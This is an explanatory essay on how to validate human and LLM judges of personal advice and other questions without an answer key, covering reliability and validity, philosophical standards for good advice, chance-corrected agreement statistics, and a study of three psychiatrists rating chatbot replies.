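# Validating evaluators of personal advice and other questions that have no answer key

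## Judges, answer keys and the meaning of validity

In evaluation research, a judge, or evaluator, is a person, a panel or an AI model that scores pieces of work or chooses between them. Validating a judge means finding out whether its verdicts are good enough for how people use them. This is routine for arithmetic or spelling, because anyone can compare the verdict with a correct answer. A correct answer established independently of the judge is called ground truth. No ground truth is available for personal advice, or for much else that people and AI models judge, such as essays, designs and counselling sessions.

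Suppose someone has an offer of a better job in another city, but their partner cannot move. The person describes the situation in a few paragraphs and asks whether to take the job. In one reply, the advice is to accept, live apart for a year with weekend visits, and then reconsider. In the other, the advice is to delay the decision, first asking the employer about remote work and talking with the partner about how long they could both stand living apart. A judge reads both replies and picks the second. What evidence would show that the judge picked well?

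Many people now ask chatbots questions of this sort. Life advice makes up 15% of conversations with ChatGPT, and nearly half of it is about relationships, according to an internal OpenAI document cited in *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026), an article from the Italian news channel Sky TG24. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) examined 68,000 prompts sent to large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots). They found that between 2023 and 2026 people increasingly treated the models as authorities on subjective personal questions, such as whether to take a career risk by quitting a job.

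The judge is now often an LLM too. LLM judges grade other models on open-ended tasks where human raters would be slow and expensive, and developers also use them in training. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes one example in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Its researchers constructed artificial scenarios in which people seek relationship advice, had Claude write two replies to each, and had a separate copy of Claude grade how well the replies followed the company's written principles for the model. When such grades are used in training, the next model can learn the judge's errors as well as its sound judgments. Anthropic also acknowledges that what good guidance from AI means, and how to measure it, remain open questions.

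### Checking a judge against an answer key

When an answer key exists, a researcher can validate a judge by having it rule on each item without seeing the key, then reporting how often its verdicts differ from the key. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) used a similar check on an LLM judge that decided whether other models had answered factual questions correctly. A human annotator, following the same guidelines as the judge, graded 50 answers from each model for each type of question. The annotator and the judge agreed on 98.0% to 100% of the answers, depending on the type of question.

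With an answer key, researchers can see which kinds of mistakes lie behind an evaluator's overall score. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an LLM judge helped to decide whether references supplied by AI models were real or fabricated. Adding the judge after an automatic checker raised agreement with hand-checked labels from 46% to 96%, above the 90% that the researchers had set in advance as the condition for using the judge at scale. But they acknowledged that the 96% could not rule out a judge that called everything real. If 96 of every 100 citations in a test set are genuine, a judge that always answers "real" will score 96%. The researchers therefore also broke the results down by type of verdict. When the judge overruled the checker and declared a citation real, it was right 43 times out of 45. When it declared a citation fabricated, it was right 48 times out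 of 60. Anyone using this judge would therefore know that its "fabricated" verdicts need rechecking more than its "real" ones.

None of this is possible for the two replies about the job. If one judge picks the reply that favours accepting and another picks the reply that favours delaying, nobody can count errors to decide which judge to trust, or tell whether either has made a mistake. Nobody can show that a judge leans too far towards caution either, because there is no correct answer to compare its choices with.

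When a question has no answer key, researchers usually use human opinion instead. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) describe the standard routine. Several people rate each item, the researcher merges their ratings into one "gold label", and the judge's score is the rate at which it matches these labels. This score means something different from a score against an answer key, even though the procedure looks the same. The difference can be seen in the results of Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), who tested 21 LLM judges on both kinds of label in *Reliability without Validity*. On 350 items labelled for objective correctness, the judges matched between 64.5% and 96.4% of the labels. On 2,391 comparisons labelled by which of two replies human experts preferred, they matched between 78.8% and 85.1%, excluding items the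 experts had called a tie.

The two sets differ in subject and difficulty, so one should not read too much into the contrast. Still, if the correctness labels are sound, the best judge's missing 3.6% is error. The missing 15% on the preference labels is an unknown mixture of mistakes by the judge, careless labelling, and pairs on which a reasonable expert might have gone the other way. (Raw percentages of this kind also include matches that come about by luck.)

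### Four situations without ground truth

People say "there is no ground truth" about at least four different situations, and it matters a lot which one a judge is in.

Sometimes an answer exists but nobody can observe it. The partner in the job example may be unable to move, or may simply prefer not to, and the judge has only one party's account. Anthropic wants to train its models not to agree with a user that their partner is "definitely gaslighting" them (manipulating them into distrusting their own perceptions) after hearing one side of the story. The partner either did this or did not, but a judge cannot find out by reading the transcript more carefully. Similarly, once the person in the job example has moved, nobody can observe how their life would have gone if they had stayed.

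Some personal advice can be checked later. After two years, it will be known whether the person still has the new job or the couple are still together, but the judge has to choose between the replies today. A randomised trial at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, suggests what a judge can miss by deciding so early. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 UK residents talked with the model GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, careers or relationships, and a control group about hobbies. On review, only 0.09% of the model's messages contained potentially harmful advice. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people in the advice groups reported that they had followed the advice, yet their well-being had not improved more than the control group's. A judge reading the transcripts could have called the advice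 safe on the first day, but the researchers had to question participants again weeks later to learn that it had no lasting benefit over a chat about hobbies.

In a third kind of case, several answers are acceptable. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software design, where engineers draw diagrams of the concepts a program has to handle. Given a description of patients booking appointments with doctors, one designer may draw the receptionist as a separate element, while another includes the receptionist in a general notion of a booking. Either can be a sensible reading of the description, and an answer key that listed only one would be faulty. The two replies about the job may well both be acceptable too, but a recommendation to resign this afternoon, before the new contract has arrived, would be bad advice on almost any view.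 Because it is hard to define the one right diagram but easy to damage a decent one in a known way, Delcourt and colleagues damage diagrams and check whether the judge detects it.

Guerdan and colleagues call a rating task indeterminate when more than one rating is reasonable, and they show how the standard method goes wrong on such tasks. Suppose that ten raters all consider both replies about the job reasonable. The researcher makes them choose one, and seven choose the reply for delaying, perhaps because it sounds more careful. The gold label is now "delay", and a judge that picks the reply for accepting loses a point, although all ten raters found that reply reasonable too. If the researcher had let them tick every reply they found reasonable, their answers would have shown that both were acceptable. In an experiment with five commercial LLMs that rated text for toxicity, the judge that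 ranked best under the standard method performed 34% worse than the one Guerdan and colleagues selected after allowing for indeterminacy.

Lastly, there may be no fact to be right about, as with whether coffee tastes better than tea. How much a career should count against daily life with a partner may be another such question. Two people could agree on every fact and forecast about the move, weigh career and partner differently, and neither be mistaken. How much of personal advice is like this is disputed, and depends on what one thinks makes advice good. This case is easily confused with that of the diagrams, where a judge can still fail by approving a bad one. On coffee and tea, a judge can only be right or wrong about people, for instance in predicting that a particular person will prefer coffee, because that question has an answer.

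The job question has elements of all four, so no single validation method will cover it. Following people up works for outcomes that eventually occur, but it can't show what would have happened if someone who left had stayed. Planting flaws in a sound answer works where several answers are acceptable, because the damaged version is worse than the original. Some statistical methods estimate each judge's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among several judges, but they assume that a hidden correct answer exists. They could still produce an accuracy figure for verdicts about coffee and tea, but it would be meaningless because those verdicts have no correct answer to match.

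### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated, by the same judge or by others. Validity is the degree to which a judge's scores reflect what people think they reflect when using them for a particular purpose. A measurement can be almost perfectly reliable without being valid. For example, any two people who carefully count the words in a reply will get the same number, today and next month. But that number would be worthless, or close to it, as a score for the quality of the advice.

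LLM judges can fail in much the same way. Norman and colleagues note that a judge that always picked the first reply would agree with itself perfectly on every repeat, and they found milder forms of this bias in working systems. Two of their judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for self-agreement, where 1 is perfect. They also showed each pair in both orders, so a judge unaffected by position would choose each position half the time. Qwen chose one position in about 69% of its verdicts and Gemini 2.5 Flash in about 63%. Larger and newer models mostly did better, though not uniformly. Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a percentage point of an even split, while GPT-5.4 was eight points away.

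Reliability still matters. If a judge compares the same two replies twice, preferring the one that advises delaying on Monday and the one that advises accepting on Tuesday, the two verdicts cannot both be right. This instability is a flaw whichever reply is better. But stability is easier to achieve than validity, and a stable judge can still pick the worse reply every time.

The words "for the use they make of them" in the definition of validity also matter, because a judge can be fit for one use and unfit for another. For their trial, Luettgau and colleagues had licensed professionals (clinicians, occupational coaches, and family or relationship counsellors) grade sample replies for harm on a five-level scale, then trained small language models to predict the grades. A version that only had to separate safe replies from harmful ones, with the middle level left out, was right 96% of the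 time, while one that had to name the exact level was right 70% of the time. One might reasonably rely on the first to stop dangerous messages but hesitate to use the second for fine comparisons. Neither figure measures how well a model can choose between two harmless replies to a person with a job offer.

Psychologists distinguish several kinds of evidence for validity, two of which matter most here. Criterion validity is the degree to which a judge's scores agree with an outside measure, such as the person's well-being a year later. Construct validity is the degree to which the scores track a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as "good advice" or "empathy", rather than something that often accompanies it, such as length or a warm tone. Agreement with labels may not help establish construct validity. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that such agreement is uninformative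 wherever an instrument that uses only surface features could have matched the labels equally well.

Either kind of evidence requires someone to decide first what the judge is supposed to track. For the job offer, the criterion might be income in two years, whether the couple stay together, or what the person thinks of the decision at sixty. These criteria could easily favour different replies, so a judge that did well by one might do badly by another.

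## What could make a judgment of personal advice correct

Suppose a judge prefers the reply that advises delaying to the one that advises accepting the job. The judge could be right in several senses. The person might end up better off for delaying, or might endorse that advice. Delaying might have been the sounder choice given what anyone could know at the time, or the choice that competent advisers would approve. Or there may be no correct choice between the replies, only better and worse reasons for each. These standards often favour the same reply, so people giving or judging advice have to decide which standard they are using only when the standards conflict.

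### Leaving the person better off

People ask for advice because they want their lives to go better, so a natural test of advice is whether it has that effect. By this test, a kind, articulate and well-regarded adviser still fails if their advice leaves people worse off than they would otherwise have been.

Philosophers usually distinguish three accounts of what it is to be better off, which Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). On the first, how well off someone is depends on how their life feels to them. Psychologists measure something close to this by asking people. Diener and Diener (1996) define subjective well-being as a person's evaluation of their own life, which includes both a considered judgment of satisfaction and pleasant or unpleasant emotions. The judgment and the emotions don't always match. A year after moving, the person might be satisfied with how their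 life is going but lonely most evenings.

On another account, a life goes well when the person gets what they want, whether or not it feels good. Someone who wants above all to run a department by forty may be right to take a job that will exhaust them. Defenders of this view usually count only the desires a person would have if well informed, since people often want things because they misunderstand them.

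On the last account, some things, such as close relationships, achievement and health, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. If the person moves and drifts away from everyone they love, they have lost something even if they don't miss those people. This account also explains what seems wrong with the life of someone who is happy only because they don't know their partner is having an affair. Its weakness is that somebody has to write the list of goods, and the person receiving the advice may reject it.

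### Having the person's endorsement

Perhaps the person being advised should decide what counts as good advice. They know things about their life that no adviser does, and they will have to live with the result. *What are the Key Characteristics of a 'Good' Psychotherapy?* argues similarly that if therapists take respect for autonomy seriously, patients should help define which outcomes count.

A person can endorse advice that left them worse off. Someone might follow advice to turn down the job for their partner's sake, be somewhat less happy as a result, and still think on reflection that the advice was right.

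Endorsement on first reading is a weak version of the standard, because people readily endorse what they hoped to hear. A stronger version asks what the person would endorse if they knew the relevant facts and had time to think. They may like the plan of weekend visits until they learn that the journey takes six hours each way. The cost of the stronger version is that the fully informed person is partly imaginary, so somebody has to work out what that person would say. (One person can also have preferences that conflict with each other, even at a single moment.)

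It also matters when one asks, because a choice can change the person who makes it. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach a person what it is like to have them, which the person could not have learned otherwise, and that some also change what the person cares about most. Having a first child typically does both.

In standard decision theory, a person gives each possible outcome a value, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option and chooses the option with the highest total. Paul argues that transformative choices undermine this method in two ways. First, if an outcome's value depends on what it is like to live through, a person who cannot know what that is like cannot assign the value. Second, if the experience will change their preferences, they have one set before the choice and another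 after it, with no obvious reason to base the choice on either set. Paul proposes that people can accept or decline such an experience according to whether they want to discover who they would become.

Suppose the person now rates life in the new city at 4 out of 10 and staying at 7. If they move, the job will make them more ambitious, and they will come to rate the new city at 8 and staying at 5. If they stay, their ratings will not change. They will be glad of their choice either way, so a researcher who interviewed them after two years could not use their answer to decide which advice had been better.

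Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, replies to both parts of the argument. He argues that people who don't know how much they would value an outcome can treat this like any other uncertainty and assign probabilities to the possible values, drawing on what similar people reported after making the same choice. Paul objects that people who choose their future from statistics about others give up something important, because they no longer choose from their own view of their lives. That objection has less force against an adviser, who never had an inside view of the person's future.

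*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2019) proposes that a person whose preferences change should take a weighted average of the values held by their past, present and future selves. In the example, with equal weight on the present self and the self who has moved, moving scores (4 + 8) / 2 = 6 and staying scores 7, so they should stay. If the present self gets a weight of only 0.2, moving scores 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.2, and they should move. The calculation also assumes that a 7 means the same to both selves.

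This reply seems to show that a person can choose rationally in such cases. It is less help to someone validating a judge, because the verdict now depends on the weights, and observing the person will not reveal which weights are right. The problem does not arise for many job moves, which are not transformative in Paul's sense because most adults have already changed jobs or cities and have some idea what it is like.

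### Being sound at the time

If eight in ten couples in this position get through a year apart, the person could still follow the advice to accept and be in one of the couples that separate. The advice may have been good by this standard, because the adviser could not have known which couples would separate. An adviser can use only the information available when they write, so a standard that relies on later information cannot guide them.

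People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate the decisions in 15 short medical cases. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead, and the operation succeeded in one version of the case and killed the man in the other. The students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). On average they gave the physician 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had the same information in both versions.

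Across seven such pairs of cases, a good outcome raised the average rating by 0.70. Students rated the successful version higher in 44.3% of comparisons and the failed version higher in 9.3%. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings showed the bias too.

The original study had only twenty students, but its result has held up. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people online. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could remember an earlier rating and repeat it. The gap between ratings after success and after failure was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, larger than in the original. Among people who said that outcomes should not count, the gap was still 0.64 standard deviations, though with a wide margin of error (0.21 to 1.08).

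People might take a death as a sign that the physician missed something, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles, telling 40 participants to assume that a fair roulette wheel determined the outcomes. In one gamble, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The gamble's outcome affected their ratings even when he took the $200 instead. They rated that decision 15.1 on average if they learned that he would have lost the gamble, and 9.3 if he would have won.

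In their last experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine another student choosing between two decks of cards. A red card would win $20 for both of them. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. In half the scenarios, the student drew first from the unknown deck, put the card back, and then switched to the half-red deck. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has few red ones, but not after a red card. The student who lost the first draw therefore made the better decision by switching. Yet when the student won both times, 13 of 29 participants became more willing to let that student choose for them and one became less willing. When the student lost both times, 3 of 29 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

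Anyone who wants a human judge's view of whether advice was sound should therefore get it before telling the judge what happened. Outcomes are still useful evidence in some circumstances, as Baron and Hershey acknowledge. If a judge doesn't know what the adviser knew, a disaster is some reason to suspect that the adviser overlooked something. Outcomes from a series of similar decisions can also correct beliefs about probabilities. If couples who follow the advice to live apart keep breaking up, advisers should stop assuming that eight in ten will stay together. Outcomes are therefore much more informative about a chatbot that gives similar advice to thousands of people than about a single reply.

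Soundness also covers what the adviser could have found out. The reply that advises delaying tells the person to ask the employer about remote work, which is a good idea even if the employer refuses. But soundness depends partly on other standards, because judging whether a bet was good requires the value of each outcome as well as its probability, and those values depend on what makes the person better off or what they would endorse.

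### Having the approval of competent advisers

Experienced advisers have seen many people face similar choices and notice things the person asking does not. When nobody can wait for the outcome, the best standard available may be whether such advisers would approve of the advice. But it is unclear how anyone could tell which advisers are competent without already knowing which advice is good.

The philosopher David Hume faced the same problem with art in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He accepted that beauty belongs to the observer's feelings and not to the object, but he thought it absurd to rank John Ogilby, a minor poet, with Milton. He proposed that the standard is the joint verdict of "true judges", people of good sense and delicate perception who have practised judging a particular art, compared many works, and freed themselves from prejudice.

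Hume used "delicacy" to mean the ability to detect small qualities in a mixture, and he illustrated it with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. One finds it good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other detects iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume adds that their taste would have been just as delicate if nobody had emptied the barrel, but harder to prove.

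These qualities carry over to advice fairly well. A delicate reader might notice that someone asking about a job wrote three sentences about the salary and none about the work. A practised adviser has helped many people with similar decisions and compared different ways of handling them. Hume's unprejudiced critic judges a work from the position of its intended audience. An unprejudiced adviser would likewise think from the client's position and not let their own divorce, for example, shape the advice.

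Critics have charged that Hume's account is circular because it defines good works as those that true judges approve, and true judges as those who approve good works. Hume saw the difficulty and replied that whether someone has good sense or is free from prejudice is a question of fact, which people can investigate like any other. Peter Kivy defended him along these lines in *Hume's Standard of Taste: Breaking the Circle* (1967). One can likewise check how many clients an adviser has seen, or whether they have a stake in the decision, without looking at their verdicts.

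This avoids the circularity but leaves open whether people with these qualities recognise better advice. Training, at least, does not guarantee better results in psychotherapy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Psychotherapy* (2026) describes a well-known study in which professors with no training as therapists achieved similar results to professionals, mostly with depressed or anxious male students. There is also evidence that clinical experience improves some outcomes, though researchers dispute which ones.

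Hume also used the test of time. Fashion or authority can make a bad poet popular for a while, but Homer pleased readers in Athens and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later. This test works less well for advice. General maxims, such as not resigning before the new contract is signed, may survive generations of use, but later generations will not read a reply written for one person about one job.

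Scholars still disagree about which standard of taste Hume meant. Friday (1998), in *Hume's Sceptical Standard of Taste*, finds hints of several in Hume's essay, including rules, the decision of judges, an ideal spectator and the test of time. Anyone borrowing from Hume to evaluate advice also has to choose among them, because checking a reply against rules differs from asking a panel to judge it.

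### Having better or worse reasons, with no correct verdict

Hume thought that some disagreements cannot be settled. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and none of these preferences is a mistake. Two equally competent advisers, one aged 28 and the other 55, could likewise weigh the job and the partner differently.

People who think that no verdict is correct here can still think that a reply has faults. It can give a reason that is false, such as the wrong rent for the new city, or one that is irrelevant or doesn't support the recommendation. It can also leave out something important, such as the partner's work. A judge can be right or wrong about whether a reply has these faults without ranking the recommendations, and both replies might be free of them.

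Philosophers such as Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang argue that, although reasons can be better or worse, there isn't always one correct reply with the better reasons overall. They argue from small improvements. Suppose neither moving nor staying seems better, and the employer then adds £100 a year to the offer. If the options had been exactly equal, the extra money should make moving seem better. If it doesn't, then they were not equal, and neither was better, so the values at stake don't fit on one precise scale. Someone could reply that the person is just unsure which option is better, and that £100 is too little to remove the doubt. The argument is persuasive only if the extra money would still not make moving seem better to someone who knew everything relevant.

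Some therapists go further and tie good reasons less closely to truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes the psychoanalyst Stephen Mitchell's view that analysis is like writing history, in that many accounts of the same life can be adequate. On his view, the test of an account is whether it is useful, easy to grasp and enriching. This seems too permissive for advice, because a false story such as "my partner has always held me back" might pass all three tests for someone who wants to leave.

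### Client, professional and society

The standards described so far don't specify who applies them. *A tripartite model of mental health and therapeutic outcomes* (Strupp and Hadley, 1977), an influential paper on this problem in psychotherapy, argues that three parties judge the results of therapy, each by a different standard. Clients want to feel content. Society, including family and employers, wants people to behave predictably and meet their obligations. Mental health professionals look for a personality that is sound by the standards of their theories. Each party's verdict can be favourable or unfavourable, which gives eight combinations. When the verdicts differ, each party can still be right by its own standard.

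People can reasonably disagree about whether the same advice was good. Someone who follows advice to take a job and move away might be happier a year later, while their partner, left with the lease and the care of an elderly dog, might reasonably think the advice was terrible. A counsellor might think the person had once again left to avoid a difficult conversation. *Negative effects in psychotherapy* (Rozental, Castonguay and colleagues, 2018) gives a milder example, in which a patient becomes more assertive with relatives and they may judge the change differently from the patient.

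Surveys find such differences in what people want from help. In *Consensus derived client outcomes and clinician actions*, a study of online chat counselling for young people, panels of young people, researchers and clinicians rated possible outcomes. All three groups valued feeling heard and validated, but 81% of the young people rated "goals, answers and direction" as very important or essential, compared with 55% of the clinicians. A clinician judging the two replies about the job might give little credit for a clear recommendation, which may be what the person came for. *Co-prioritization of mental health recovery outcomes and scales* reports that policymakers, health workers and patients in Peru all chose symptoms, quality of life and everyday functioning as measures of recovery, but patients added emotional balance and personal growth.

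Verdicts can still be wrong under Strupp and Hadley's model. A client can misremember how they felt, relatives can be wrong about whether someone neglected an obligation, and a professional's theory of healthy personality can be false. A single party can also give conflicting answers. In *How do we know whether treatment has failed?*, McLeod, Stänicke and colleagues (2024) found that young clients' own accounts of counselling often diverged from their questionnaire scores. The model does not determine whose standard should prevail when all three parties have judged accurately but disagree. For personal advice, there is a good case for starting with the standard of the person who asked, but the partner also has to live with the decision.

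### The evidence each standard calls for

The evidence a researcher needs to validate a judge depends on the standard of correctness, and it may have to come from the partner or a professional as well as from the person who asked.

| Good advice is advice that... | Evidence that would bear on a judge's verdict |
|---|---|
| makes the person's life feel better | Later reports of satisfaction and mood, compared with those of similar people who received different advice |
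| gets the person what they want | Their aims, recorded before the choice and again afterwards, and whether they achieved them |
| secures objective goods | Facts about their relationships, health and work, set against a list of goods that somebody is prepared to defend |
| the person endorses | Their opinion on first reading, after learning the relevant facts, and later, with a stated view on how to weigh earlier and later preferences |
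| was sound at the time | What the adviser knew or could have asked, the probabilities that this information supported, and the value of each outcome |
| competent advisers would approve | Separate verdicts from advisers whom the researcher chose for their practice, breadth of comparison and impartiality, without regard to their verdicts |
| rests on good reasons, where no verdict is correct | Checks on whether each reason is true and relevant, whether the reply omits anything important, and whether the reasons support the recommendation |

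## Agreement between raters

Before researchers merge several people's ratings into gold labels, they can check how far those people agree. If raters who cannot see each other's scores agree more often than chance would produce, something in the replies must be influencing them all, though it need not be the quality of the advice. Omar, Dror and colleagues argue in *AltRA-Test* (2026) that agreement clearly above chance is a sign of a shared signal even on subjective tasks, where agreement may be modest.

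### Correcting for chance

Suppose two raters read 100 pairs of replies, and each prefers the warmer reply in 80 of them. They agree on 74 pairs, which sounds respectable. But if their choices were otherwise unrelated, both would pick the warmer reply in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and the cooler one in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68% by luck. Cohen's kappa removes this luck from the match rate:

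kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.19

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each rater had preferred the warmer reply in only half the pairs, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 74% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.48. Kappa discounts the agreement produced by the raters' shared preference for warmth even if the warmer replies were better, so it cannot show whether that preference was a mistake.

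For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies, rather than from differences between raters or leftover inconsistency. It therefore depends on the replies as well as the raters. If all the replies are about equally good, small differences of opinion can bring it close to zero. Conversely, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) acknowledges choosing samples with a wide range of scores, which raised its agreement figures.

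Krippendorff's alpha compares how much raters disagree about the same reply with how much randomly paired scores would differ. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when raters agree less than chance. A negative value can mean that one rater is stricter. Suppose one rater gives every reply a 2 and another gives every reply a 4, so neither distinguishes between replies. Alpha is then about −1, because the two raters always differ, while two scores drawn at random from the pool would match about half the time.

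### Random error and shared error

When raters are inconsistent, even an excellent judge will correlate poorly with their scores. The attenuation formula gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the judge × reliability of the raters)

Suppose an LLM judge's scores have a reliability of 0.80 and a single human rater's have 0.45. Random error then multiplies the correlation between them by √(0.80 × 0.45) = 0.6, so a researcher would observe 0.54 instead of 0.90. Dividing the observed 0.54 by 0.6 recovers the 0.90, and the researcher can conclude that the judge is much better than the observed correlation suggests.

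That conclusion assumes that each reply has one true score, and that the errors of the judge and the rater are unrelated to that score and to each other. Both assumptions are doubtful for personal advice. If two good advisers would reasonably score a reply differently, the formula treats their difference as error. If the judge and the rater both overrate long replies, part of the 0.54 comes from that shared mistake, and dividing by 0.6 magnifies it.

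Researchers can reduce random error by averaging several raters. If r is the reliability of one rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If single raters' scores correlate at r = 0.45, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 0.71 and the average of ten has a reliability of 0.89, because raters' random errors tend to cancel out. Averaging over replies helps in the same way. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, people and LLM judges scored 300 samples of AI behaviour for several traits. On single samples, the intraclass correlation between people and LLM judges was only 0.12 for deference and 0.51 for guardedness, but agreement improved substantially when the researchers averaged the scores for each of the 25 models.

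Averaging ratings does not remove errors that the raters share. In a simple example, each score is the sum of the reply's quality, a liking for warmth that all raters have in common, and the rater's own random error. These parts are uncorrelated and have variances of 1, 1 and 2. Two raters' scores then correlate at (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5, because quality and warmth affect both raters' scores in the same way. One rater's scores also correlate with quality at 0.5. Averaging 16 raters cuts the random variance from 2 to 0.125 and raises reliability to 0.94, but the average correlates with quality at only 0.69. Adding more raters cannot raise that correlation above 0.71, because averaging does not reduce the effect of the shared liking for warmth. A researcher can calculate the reliability from the ratings alone, but not the correlation with quality. Statistical models that infer each rater's accuracy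 from patterns of agreement have the same problem.

LLM judges may be especially prone to shared errors because developers train them on overlapping text in similar ways. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 LLM judges with human raters on questions and answers in Indian languages. Averaging more judges brought the result closer to what the judges had in common, but not to the human ratings.

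### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

One might expect psychiatrists to agree about mental health advice, since they have similar training and clinical guidelines. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, tested this expectation with invented messages that varied in clinical severity and directness. One message about drinking only hinted that the writer's after-work routine had become "more... elaborate", while a blunter version described heavy drinking and trouble at work. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages, giving 360 replies.

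Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the scales, practising on other examples and discussing their differences. They then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist was below 0.40 on every factor, which is poor by a common convention.

| Factor | Intraclass correlation, one psychiatrist | Intraclass correlation, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
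|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

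Jafari and colleagues stress that the psychiatrists disagreed most where mistakes could be most dangerous. The psychiatrists' scores deviated by an average of 0.602 points on replies about hallucinations, 0.598 on suicidal thoughts, 0.566 on self-harm and 0.461 on ADHD. The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

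Much of the disagreement was a steady difference in strictness. Psychiatrist A scored higher than psychiatrist C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. The widest gap was on boundaries, the factor for whether a reply makes the AI's limits clear and advises professional help when needed. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. A gave 170 replies a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. This explains the negative alpha, as in the earlier case where one rater always gives 2 and another always gives 4. The intraclass correlation for boundaries is slightly above zero, so the psychiatrists did not rank the replies in opposite orders.

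In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Psychiatrist A's first concern was whether a reply could hurt someone, and A was content with safe replies that did little else. B worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and not try again. C considered cultural context crucial, and gave high marks for boundaries only when the reply reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. For A, it was enough that the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists applied coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, and that neither averaging nor further discussion would resolve their differences.

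Disagreement between raters does not show that there is no truth about which replies were good. People can disagree for years about questions that have answers. For example, a study of users could answer whether cold replies make people close the chat. Other parts of the disagreement look more like differences in values. A and C might agree about how users react to disclaimers and still disagree about how many users an AI should risk putting off to be clear about what it is.

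The rubric also seems to have caused some of the disagreement. It describes a 2 on boundaries as a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans, and a 4 as one that clearly states the AI's role and recommends professional care when warranted. A reply that recommends a doctor, diagnoses nothing and never mentions being an AI meets half of each description. Rater A could reasonably give it a 4 and rater C a 2. The average would be a 3, which describes a reply that has a partial disclaimer and is still a little too directive, but this reply has no disclaimer. If the raters had recorded separately whether the reply identified itself as AI and whether it recommended professional help, A and C might have agreed on both and differed only on how much each mattered.

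On Jafari and colleagues' harm scales, 5 means no foreseeable harm. C gave the highest scores for severity and likelihood of harm, and they infer from this that C saw the most danger. But if C used the scales as written, C thought the replies were safer than the other raters did, which also makes it harder to attribute C's scores to a generally stricter philosophy.

The psychiatrists also had little context. They saw a single message and reply, and B remarked that each rater had to imagine the person asking and might imagine someone different. The study did not test whether raters would agree more if they were told the person's age, history and circumstances.

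Three raters is also a small sample, and all three trained in the United States. Because only one psychiatrist represented each philosophy, the study cannot separate the effect of the philosophy from that of the individual's habits. People who explain their scores afterwards may give a tidier account than the reasoning they used. Each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so the study cannot show how often they would have given the same reply a different score. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof that needs replication with other panels.

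By the Spearman-Brown formula, a larger panel of 32 psychiatrists would raise the reliability of the average boundaries score to 0.75, which counts as excellent under the same convention. Another 32 from the same population would then give similar averages, but that would not settle whether an AI must say that it is an AI. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts state their approach before rating and that researchers keep the scores separated by approach.

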